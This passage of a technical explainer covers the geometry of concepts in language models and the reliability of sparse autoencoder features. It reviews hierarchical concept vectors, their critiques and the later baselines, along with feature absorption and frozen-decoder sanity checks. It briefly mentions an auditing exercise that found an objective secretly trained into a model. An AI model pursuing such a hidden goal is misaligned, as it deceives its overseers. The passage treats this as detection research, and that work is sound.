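Applying any invertible matrix to a model's representations keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel, so a concept with a linear probe before the change still has one afterwards. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties of this kind hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none. However, an invertible matrix may not preserve right angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation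 hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same.

Whether two concepts are perpendicular depends on the choice of inner product, the rule for computing dot products. In 2024, Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed the causal inner product, which makes two concepts perpendicular if each can change without the other. A person's sex and the language of a text are an example, since a model could produce "king", "queen", "roi" or "reine".

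Their estimate of it uses whitening, which the previous section described as a way to equalise the variance in all directions. If γ(y) is the unembedding of token y, E[γ] the average unembedding and Cov(γ) the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, the new vector is

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Transforming the unembeddings and applying the matching transformation to the final activations keeps the output probabilities unchanged. Ordinary dot products then serve as the causal inner product, and the same vector can represent a concept in both the activations and the unembeddings.

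### Hierarchies as right angles

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends this account from opposites, such as male and female, to categories, such as "animal". Under its definition, adding the "animal" vector to the final activation must make animal words more likely without changing the relative probability of narrower concepts, such as mammals and birds.

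Adding a vector v to the final activation raises the score of each token y by v · g(y). If the dot product with "dog" were larger than with "cat", adding the "animal" vector would also shift probability from cats to dogs. A perfect "animal" vector must therefore have the same dot product with every animal word and, with a suitable choice of origin, a dot product of 0 with every other word. Park and colleagues choose the vector's length so that its dot product with each animal word equals its own squared length.

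They then prove that the "mammal" vector is the "animal" vector plus a refinement perpendicular to it. For example, let "animal" be (2, 0), "mammal" (2, 1) and "bird" (2, −1). The refinement for "mammal" is (0, 1), and the difference between "mammal" and "bird" is (0, 2). Both are perpendicular to "animal". The "mammal" and "animal" vectors themselves are not perpendicular, and their cosine is 0.89.

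Park and colleagues prove that natural categories form simplices in their framework. A simplex here is a shape with one corner for each alternative in a set, so mammal, bird and fish form a triangle, and adding reptile makes a tetrahedron.

These theorems hold only if perfect concept vectors exist, which Park and colleagues do not expect in a trained model. To see how close real models come to this ideal, they used WordNet, a database that arranges English words into a hierarchy of meanings, where "dog" falls under "mammal" and "mammal" under "animal". They kept every meaning with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, which left 593 noun meanings and 364 verb meanings.

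For each category, they estimated a vector by linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which the category's words are far from other words and close to one another. They used only some of the category's words to estimate the vector and checked it on the others. This check is necessary because with 2,048 dimensions and a few dozen words, some vector will always fit the words used to build it.

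For most noun meanings, the projections of unseen members, divided by the vector's squared length, were near 1, as the theory predicts, while those of random words were near 0. The pattern disappeared when Park and colleagues shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens. The results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar.

### Feelings, nonsense and six tokens

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, focuses its criticism on the right angles and simplices, which it considers trivial in high-dimensional spaces, rather than on the test on unseen words. An earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, had applied Park and colleagues' code to two new lists of words. One contained emotions under headings such as joy, sadness and anger. The other had five meaningless categories of about a hundred words each, such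 as "toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus, submarine".

The emotions and the meaningless categories both gave much the same pictures as the animals. The words for joy seemed perpendicular to those for sadness, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions, and the meaningless categories formed neat simplices. Golechha and colleagues later replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random ones and got the same shapes.

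A vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions shows how this can happen. We assume that whitening makes the six token vectors perpendicular to one another, each with length 1. We call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes". We then divide the bleggs into three kinds, with a as the only "lant", b as the only "nant" and c as the only "blip".

Let the vector for each category be the mean of its token vectors. This is what Park and colleagues' estimator gives when a category's tokens vary equally in all directions. Then

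- blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and lant = a, so blegg · lant = 1/3
- blegg · blegg = 3 × 1/9 = 1/3
- blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- blegg · (lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- (blegg − rube) · (lant − nant) = 0, because rube has no tokens in common with either kind

Every relation that the theory predicts for animals and mammals also holds for bleggs and lants, though these last two words mean nothing. (Golechha and colleagues add the token vectors without dividing by three, which would make the third line −2, but their argument also works with the mean.) The same calculation works for any category inside a larger one. If the larger category has n tokens, the dot product of its vector with itself is 1/n, and so is the dot product of its vector with that of any category inside it.

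Gemma has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make them all perpendicular. But random vectors with that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the relations still hold approximately. The simplices are even weaker evidence. Any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, which random points in a high-dimensional space practically never do.

### The added baselines

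In a public reply to the critics, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described several that the revised paper added. All of them measure the cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors, which should be 0 if the theory is right.

| Token vectors | Parent and child categories | Cosine near 0? |
|---|---|---|
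| Real | True parent | Yes |
| Real | Random parent | No |
| Shuffled | Child's words all included in the parent's | Yes |
| Shuffled | Training words split between the estimates | No |
| Real | Training words split between the estimates | Yes |

The random parents show that high dimension alone does not produce a cosine of 0 between the parent vector and the difference between child and parent. If the child and parent vectors were unrelated, perpendicular and of equal length, this cosine would be −0.71. It is 0 only if the child's vector is the parent's vector plus a part perpendicular to it.

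The critics were right that shuffled tokens pass the test when the child's words are all among the parent's. A made-up child category of "dog", "sandwich" and "running" is perpendicular in the required sense to any larger list that contains those three words, as in the example with six tokens.

Splitting the training words separates the two explanations. When the parent and child estimates no longer use nested sets of words, the shuffled vectors fail the test and the real ones still pass. This is probably because real animal words share a component, so a vector estimated from some animals also fits others. Shuffled or random vectors have no such shared component beyond the words used in the estimate.

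The split may not have removed all the overlap. A later replication that followed Park and colleagues' procedure drew 70% of each category's words independently, so about 70% of the child's training words would also be among the parent's. Completely separate samples would be a stricter test, but the gap between real and shuffled vectors under the same split is still evidence of structure that comes from the model's training.

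Park also disputed the picture of joy and sadness. Its axes came from sadness and from all the emotions together, so it had no separate estimate of the joy vector. When Park estimated both vectors from the same word lists, their cosine was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random directions in 2,048 dimensions. A positive cosine is reasonable because joy and sadness are both emotions. Their opposition lies in the difference between the vectors, which is why Kozlowski and Boutyline built their axes by subtracting antonyms.

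### Co-occurrence as an explanation

The remaining question is why related words should share components in this way. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace it to how often words appear near each other. If P(i) and P(j) are the frequencies of two words and P(i, j) is the frequency with which they occur together, they measure the excess as

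M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½ (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)))

The dot products between word2vec's word vectors approximate these values. Nava and Wyart found that, in English Wikipedia, the average of M falls with the number of steps d between two words in the WordNet hierarchy, roughly as 1.967 × exp(−1.235d). Each extra step reduces it by about 71%.

This decay alone predicts a hierarchy. Take flower and tree, which both fall under "plant", and bird and fish, which both fall under "animal". Each word is 0 steps from itself, 2 from its sibling and 4 from the other two, so the formula gives dot products of 1.967, 0.166 and 0.014. The resulting 4 × 4 matrix has these eigenvectors:

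- (1, 1, 1, 1), common to all four words, with eigenvalue 2.16
- (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates plants from animals, with eigenvalue 2.11
- (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), which separate flower from tree and bird from fish, both with eigenvalue 1.80

Nava and Wyart prove that the same order holds for any regular binary tree in which M is positive and decreases with distance. After the first component, broad divisions come before fine ones.

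To test the prediction in Gemma-2B, they sampled up to 5,000 binary trees of 15 words below each of 21 starting concepts. They compared the first k eigenvectors of the matrix of actual dot products with those predicted by the Wikipedia formula. The score is 1 if both sets span the same subspace, and it averages k/15 for a random subspace. The predicted eigenvectors came from Wikipedia and WordNet data and were not fitted to Gemma's vectors.

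Two shuffles served as null baselines. The global shuffle reassigns vectors to words across the whole vocabulary. The within-tree shuffle keeps the same 15 vectors and changes only their positions in the tree. This control is stricter because 15 related words could resemble one another without forming a hierarchy.

Gemma's unembeddings and word2vec vectors scored above both baselines. The paper plots the scores but does not give them as numbers. With smaller trees of seven words, 144 starting concepts qualified, and most scored above the within-tree shuffle. The result also held with a different formula for the decay and without whitening, so it does not depend on the causal inner product.

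Nava and Wyart then repeated the parent-child test on artificial vectors built only from the decay formula, with no language model and no mechanism for handling categories. The cosines were again close to 0, though more scattered than in Gemma, and using random parents moved them well away from 0.

The right angles are therefore not evidence that Gemma has a special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that function does not drive this organisation. Their experiments show that co-occurrence alone can produce the pattern, but not that it did so in Gemma, and they acknowledge that the theory does not yet cover how transformers learn. A later section considers whether language statistics explain similarities between models in general.

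Only part of Park and colleagues' claim holds up. Words in the same category share a component, which also appears in words not used to estimate it, and a subcategory's vector is roughly its parent's vector plus a refinement. The simplices are not evidence for this, and the right angles are evidence only when the parent and child vectors are estimated from different words.

This evidence mostly concerns the unembedding table, which is the same for every text. Nava and Wyart also checked activations halfway through Gemma-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using single words or short names such as "Sea Turtle" as prompts. The hierarchy was much weaker there, though still above both baselines. Nava and Wyart left out words with several meanings, so their tests do not show where a word like "bat" would fall when only context distinguishes the animal from the sports equipment.

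## Sparse autoencoders as a way to list and arrange features

Probes and contrast pairs can only find concepts that a researcher has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a long list of directions from unlabelled activations, and the researcher then works out what each one represents. These directions are vectors in the same space as the activations, so their positions can also serve as a map.

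### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input. It turns an activation x into a list of strengths a, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

a = σ(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b_enc and b_dec are learned constants, and σ is a function that sets low values to zero. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls the hidden units latents and keeps the word "feature" for the properties that the language model represents, because a latent may not match any of them. A latent fires when its strength is above zero. The decoder has one vector for each latent, and together these vectors form the dictionary.

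The dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has dimensions. For example, Gemma-2-2b's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and researchers often study them with SAEs of about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The average number of latents that fire on a token, known as L0, is far smaller, often below 100.

A toy dictionary can reuse the "city" and "South America" directions from the first section, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), with a third direction for "music", (1, 0). The encoder uses the same three vectors, both constants are zero, and σ sets any value of 0.5 or less to zero. For the activation (0.4, 2.2), the SAE works as follows:

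1. The dot products with the three directions are 2 for "city", 1 for "South America" and 0.4 for "music". The last is not zero because the "music" direction overlaps with the other two.
2. The threshold removes the 0.4, which leaves the strengths (2, 1, 0).
3. The decoder computes 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.4, 2.2), which is exactly the original activation.

Training adjusts the matrices and constants to reduce a loss such as

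loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × number of latents that fire

With λ = 0.1, the loss here is 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. Using "city" alone would leave a squared error of 1 and give a loss of 1.1, so including "South America" lowers the loss. If "South America" had a strength of only 0.3, leaving it out would add 0.09 to the error but reduce the sparsity penalty by 0.1, so the loss would be lower without it.

Many SAEs penalise the sum of the strengths because gradient descent cannot directly minimise a count. Others, called TopK SAEs, keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on activations from 500 million tokens of text, and added a term to the loss to revive latents that had stopped firing.

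### Labelling the latents

Training produces numbered vectors without names. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) labelled them with an automatic method from OpenAI. A language model reads the texts on which a latent fires most strongly and proposes a description. A model then uses the description to predict how strongly the latent will fire on other texts, and the score measures how well the predictions match the real values.

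Labels like these let researchers search a model for things they did not know to test for. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise in which several teams had to identify the objective that developers had secretly trained into a model. One team found it quickly by checking which latents fired when the model discussed worrying behaviour, then looking at the training texts where the same latents fired.

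A label based on the examples that activate a latent most strongly may not fit the weaker ones, which are far more numerous. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises this problem with the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. Most of the time when this latent fires, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

Precision and recall describe how well a latent matches its label. Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured both in *A is for Absorption*, using a property with a known answer, the first letter of a token. They compared the best latent for each letter in Gemma-2-2b with a linear probe for the same letter, and no SAE performed as well as the probes. Latents tended to have high precision and low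 recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0.

### Why the list is not an inventory

The number of latents an SAE has for a concept depends on the size of its dictionary. In a larger SAE, one latent for mathematics may be replaced by separate latents for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm if a researcher notices it, but it means that the number of latents is not the number of concepts a model has. *Tree SAE* (2026) notes that larger SAEs make splitting worse, and gives the example of separate latents for commas and question marks with none for punctuation in general.

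Some latents also combine several concepts. Chanin and colleagues cite work in which a second SAE, trained on the dictionary of the first, split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

Feature absorption is more serious, because the list appears to contain a concept but the corresponding latent does not fire on some of its occurrences. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1). The token "sun" then has the activation (1, 0), and "short" has (1, 1), since it also starts with S. A dictionary with the model's directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), needs two latents to reconstruct "short" exactly, while a dictionary with (1, 0) and (1, 1) needs only one. Both use one latent for every other S-word. The penalty on firing latents therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "starts with S" latent does not fire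 on "short".

Chanin and colleagues produced this effect with four artificial features at right angles to each other. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature B appeared only together with feature A, B's latent absorbed A's direction, and A's latent stopped firing whenever both features were present.

They found the same pattern in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2b. Latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. Latent 1085's vector has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter. After they removed the probe direction from its vector,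 setting the latent to zero had little effect.

Every SAE tested showed some absorption, including hundreds of published ones for Gemma-2-2b, and the rate was higher in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0. The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it only registers cases in which the main latent is completely inactive and a single other latent activates in its place. A latent that appears to track deception could have similar gaps, and the examples that activate it most strongly would not reveal them.

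### Turning the list into a map

The simplest map compares latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, so that latents with similar directions are neighbours. In 2023 Anthropic published an interactive UMAP plot of two dictionaries from a small model, with 4,096 and 512 latents. The following year, it reported that the neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet included latents for Alcatraz, the 1906 earthquake and the film *Vertigo*. Latents for relationship breakups and the phrase "catch-22" were near a latent for inner conflict.

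A second kind of map ignores the vectors and uses only which latents fire on the same texts. One way to measure this is the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If n11 is the number of passages in which both latents fire, n00 the number in which neither does, and n10 and n01 the numbers in which only one does, then

φ = (n11 × n00 − n10 × n01) / √(A × A′ × B × B′)

where A and A′ are the numbers of passages with and without the first latent, and B and B′ the same for the second.

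Suppose two latents each fire in 100 of 1,000 passages. If they are independent, they fire together in about 10, and φ is 0. If they fire together in 60, φ = (60 × 860 − 40 × 40) / 90,000 = 0.56. The share of passages in which both fire or neither fires would be 0.82 in the first case and 0.92 in the second. That measure makes almost any two rare latents look similar, whereas φ sets the chance level to zero.

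A clustering algorithm can then group the latents by either the cosines or the co-firing scores. If the two sets of groups overlap, latents that fire on the same texts also have similar directions.

### The search for parallelograms

Li and colleagues studied how SAE latents in Gemma-2-2b are arranged at three scales. At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms such as man, woman, king and queen, in which the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen". They also looked for trapezoids, in which the two steps have the same direction but different lengths. To find these shapes, they computed the differences between all pairs of decoder vectors and grouped similar differences together.

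The search found mostly noise. To understand why, Li and colleagues examined activations instead of decoder vectors, using pairs of words with known relations, such as countries and their capitals. In the earliest layer, the largest component of the differences between the paired words' activations mainly reflected word length.

A simplified example shows how much word length can distort the step from a country to its capital. Suppose each word has two coordinates. The first is 0 for a country and 1 for a capital, and the second is the number of letters. The step from Switzerland (0, 11) to Bern (1, 4) is (1, −7), and the step from Chile (0, 5) to Santiago (1, 8) is (1, 3). Their cosine is −0.89, so the steps point in nearly opposite directions, although they would be identical without the length coordinate.

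Li and colleagues removed such distractors with linear discriminant analysis, which Park and colleagues used for their category vectors, and treated each relation as a category. The parallelograms and trapezoids became much clearer. This shows that irrelevant differences can hide a relation, but it is weaker evidence that the relation was there, because the method, as with the category vectors, always fits its own training examples to some extent. Li and colleagues report no test on unseen pairs or shuffled relations. The clearer shapes also appeared in activations, so they do not establish that the SAE's own vectors form parallelograms.

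### Groups that fire together

At the middle scale, Li and colleagues used an SAE trained on layer 12, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 41. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, split them into blocks of 256 tokens, and counted two latents as co-firing if both fired anywhere in the same block. They then used only these counts to divide the latents into groups, which they call lobes.

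Grouping the latents into two lobes put those for code and mathematics in one and those for English text in the other. With three lobes, the English lobe split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers. Of the five measures of co-firing tested, φ gave the groups that best matched the geometry.

Two tests checked the match. The first compared the lobes with groups based on cosine similarity, using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The score was 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled groups. The second used a classifier trained to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder vector. The classifier's accuracy on unseen latents was 74 standard deviations above the average for random vectors.

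These figures rule out chance, but they do not measure how closely the groupings match. The standard deviation describes how much the score varies between shuffles, and with 16,000 latents it varies very little. If both groupings had two equal groups, a score 954 standard deviations above chance would be about 0.06, with about 64% of latents in matching groups, compared with 50% by chance. With ten equal groups, the score would be about 0.16. With a tenth as many latents, the same overlap would be about 95 standard deviations above chance. The actual match may be closer than in these examples, and the scores that Li and colleagues plot measure it directly.

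### What the SAE itself may contribute

The shuffles show that co-firing and position are related in this SAE, but training the SAE could create some of that relation even if the model's own features were at right angles to each other.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated one way this can happen, using five artificial features at right angles to each other. On average two were present at a time, and one, the fifth, tended to appear with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, the SAE moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the fifth feature's direction. When the fifth feature tended not to appear with the others, those latents gained a negative component of its direction. Too low an L0 therefore makes the directions of latents more similar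 if they tend to fire together and less similar if they tend not to.

Mean squared error, the usual measure of quality, does not reveal this mixing. In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, an SAE limited to 5 active latents at a time had an error of 2.73 with its mixed dictionary. The correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Having too few latents in total can cause a similar problem. *Feature Hedging* (2025) trained an SAE with one latent on two independent features. The latent learned one feature correctly, but the constant b_dec took on part of the other.

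In the artificial data, the average absolute cosine between decoder vectors was smallest when L0 was correct. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the minimum at an L0 of about 200 for one type of SAE and 250 to 300 for another. They consider the measure better at detecting an L0 that is too low than at finding the exact optimum. Li and colleagues' SAE was trained on the same layer with an L0 of 41, so some mixing is likely.

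Absorption could also contribute. Let p be the direction for a general feature such as "mathematical text", and let c and c′ be the directions for two specific features that appear only in such text. If all three are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, two latents that absorb the general feature have the directions p + c and p + c′, and their cosine is 0.5. They would often fire in the same documents and be neighbours on the map, although c and c′ are perpendicular in the model. The effect can be much weaker in practice, as with "short", where the cosine is 0.12.

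Neither mechanism has to explain the whole result. Mixing depends on which features are present at the same token, whereas Li and colleagues counted latents that fired anywhere in a block of 256 tokens. They could measure the SAE's contribution by training an SAE on artificial activations in which all features are at right angles but fire together in realistic patterns. Any lobes in its dictionary would come from the SAE. Repeating the analysis with an L0 near 200 would be a simpler check.

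### The shape of the whole dictionary

To study structure at the largest scale, Li and colleagues applied PCA to the decoder vectors and compared them with a cloud of points that spreads equally in all directions. The eigenvalues fell roughly as a power law over the first 100 components, with an exponent of −0.47 at layer 12, compared with −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. The first component therefore had about nine times the variance of the hundredth at layer 12, and about three times at layer 0.

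Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer directions. But the decay was much steeper for the decoder vectors than for the activations themselves, so the decay in the decoder vectors is not a direct measure of the space the model uses. Rare latents count as much as common ones in the dictionary, and mixing or absorption could add shared directions. An evenly spread cloud is also a weak baseline, since any group of related vectors departs from it.

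They also estimated how clustered the vectors are at each layer, but the result is hard to interpret. The measure they define should rise with clustering, yet they describe the middle layers as strongly clustered because the measure is lower there.

### Does the position of a feature matter?

Li and colleagues do not explain why the structure forms. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the superposition hypothesis is incomplete because, in its simplest form, it treats a feature's position as unimportant as long as the feature does not interfere too much with others. If that were the full picture, the features' directions could be replaced by random, nearly perpendicular ones without losing anything important, as long as the same features were present on the same texts. But the weekdays would then no longer lie in order on a circle, and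 related latents would no longer be neighbours.

The essay also cautions against treating the dictionary as the model's own list of parts. In a space where distance reflects meaning, a sentence about blue boats lies near other sentences about boats and other sentences about blue things. A clustering algorithm would find both groups, but they would result from how the space is organised rather than being its building blocks. If training an SAE resembles clustering, the same may be true of its latents.

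Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, offer an explanation for some of the structure. Overlap between features, which only caused error in the pentagon example from the first section, can help when the features tend to appear together. Suppose two words always occur together, and a network gives both the same direction, with length 0.71. Each word's reconstruction gets 0.5 from its own vector and 0.5 from the other's, for the correct total of 1. Compared with giving each word a separate direction with length 1, this uses one dimension instead of two and halves the total squared length, which matters because training often penalises large weights.

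To test this on real text, Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress and rebuild lists showing which of 10,000 common words occurred in each Wikipedia passage. With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning, such as sports and proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights. The network recovered "Beatles" poorly when the word appeared alone, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. A language model could therefore place co-firing features close together without any contribution from an SAE.

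Co-occurrence does not explain every arrangement, however. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to judge the relative position of two American cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the network could not learn the layout from co-occurrence. But it still arranged the cities as a map, and a linear probe could recover the coordinates of cities left out of the probe's training. Keeping only the two map directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%, about what guessing among four quadrants would give. The network therefore used the information in the map. Li and colleagues ran no comparable causal test on the lobes, so it remains open whether Gemma uses their arrangement.

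## Whether sparse autoencoder features belong to the model

The maps in the previous section depend on the assumption that an SAE's latents correspond to features of the language model. However, an SAE produces a dictionary for any set of vectors, so a latent with a clear label might instead reflect the words in the text, the way SAEs learn, or a chance match among tens of thousands of candidates. Researchers have tested these possibilities by using known features, randomising parts of the SAE or the whole language model, and comparing SAEs trained from different starting points.

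### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers often treat good reconstruction as a sign that an SAE has found them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on artificial 100-dimensional activations. They drew 3,200 random directions as features and built each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs had the correct settings, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time. The researchers counted a feature as found if its cosine similarity with any latent's decoder vector was above 0.8.

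The test covered TopK SAEs and three other kinds. BatchTopK fixes the number of active latents only on average over a batch, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka SAEs learn smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, and BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200. Yet these three explained about 67% of the variance, which researchers would normally consider fairly good.

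Real features differ greatly in how often they occur. In a more realistic version, the most common feature appeared in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four SAEs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

An SAE can reconstruct well while recovering so few features because some features are much more common than others. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, so finding them can explain up to about 55% of the variance. The remaining latents can raise the score further by fitting mixtures of rare features, without matching any one of them. TopK's explained variance was also similar to that of the other SAEs, although it had recovered about five times as many features.

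These features occurred independently, unlike real ones. On artificial data with hierarchies and correlations, TopK again came closest to the true features. It explained 90% of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was only 0.64. BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance, and its average cosine similarity was 0.32.

### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

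For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had to keep some of their random starting values. They used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. There were three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the decoder vectors stay random and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each decoder vector can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
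- In the frozen encoder, the encoder vectors stay random. The SAE can learn only the thresholds for firing and the decoder.

Besides explained variance, they used three common measures of quality. Interpretability measures how accurately a language model can tell from a latent's label which of 100 passages activate it. Sparse probing finds the latent that best separates texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately that latent alone can classify them. Causal editing replaces some of the latent strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it leaves everything else unchanged.

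The headline comparison gives the baselines 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for sparse probing and 0.73 for causal editing, against 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. But these figures come from different baselines. The results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160, show that no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
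|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Across all layers, Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between trained and frozen SAEs on each of these measures. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. There were only three training runs of each kind, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

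Scores also need to be compared with what a useless SAE would get. Guessing gives 0.5 on sparse probing, so the frozen decoder kept 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing and the frozen encoder kept 62%. On Llama, one frozen SAE failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing score of 0.5, but it still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. An edit that changes nothing gets about 0.5 because it leaves all the other facts alone, so the similar scores at that layer are very weak evidence that the frozen SAE edits facts as well as the trained one.

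### What the frozen parts leave free

The encoder can still learn in both decoder baselines, so a latent could come to fire on a real concept even though its frozen decoder vector points in an arbitrary direction. Interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when and how strongly a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The baselines' high scores show that these two measures do not test the decoder vectors, which the maps in the previous section use.

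The frozen encoder is a better baseline for these measures. About 30% of its latents still scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its probing scores partly reflect the dictionary's size, since some of the 73,728 latents will correlate with a given concept by chance.

The soft-frozen decoder is also not entirely random, because its vectors can align substantially with a feature without pointing straight at it. If the starting vector r is perpendicular to the feature f, the vector 0.8r + 0.6f is within the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with f, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random vector. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that the decoder's good scores cannot come from finding real features, but their calculation does not account for this partial alignment.

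These small movements matter. Tightening the limit to a minimum cosine of 0.95 lowered the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681 and explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691. When the vectors were frozen at the same kind of random start, the scores were 0.562 and 0.430. As expected, the limit had little effect on sparse probing, which does not use the decoder.

The frozen baselines therefore show that good scores on these measures don't prove that a dictionary's features are the model's own. A dictionary with the same average score could still contain many latents that match real features, so the baselines don't show that every latent is arbitrary. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of the method.

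### Sparse autoencoders trained on random models

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the random copies described in the first section. Each SAE had 64 latents per dimension, could activate 32 latents at once, and was trained on 100 million tokens.

Another control gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. Only this control scored near chance on interpretability. At the smallest model size, the trained model was clearly more interpretable than the random ones, but the gap was narrower at larger sizes.

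A random layer can preserve structure that an SAE can then find. Suppose an activation is 2c + s, where c and s are the directions of two features. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives 2Wc + Ws, which has the same strengths along two new directions, Wc and Ws. Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random MLP can make activations easier to describe with few latents, but they could not determine which of the two effects matters more.

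A latent in a random model may therefore correctly describe the activations, but what it describes comes from the text, not from anything the model learned. Such latents stay tied to particular tokens even in deeper layers. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Latents in the control with new embeddings each time had high entropy although their labels scored near chance, so high entropy suggests an abstract feature only if the latent also has an accurate label.

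Trained and random models can differ much more clearly when the property being tested cannot be read from individual tokens. Heap and colleagues cite a chess experiment in which SAEs recovered meaningful structure far better from trained transformers than from random ones.

### Agreement between different seeds

If the activations determined a unique list of features, SAEs trained from different random starting weights should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed.

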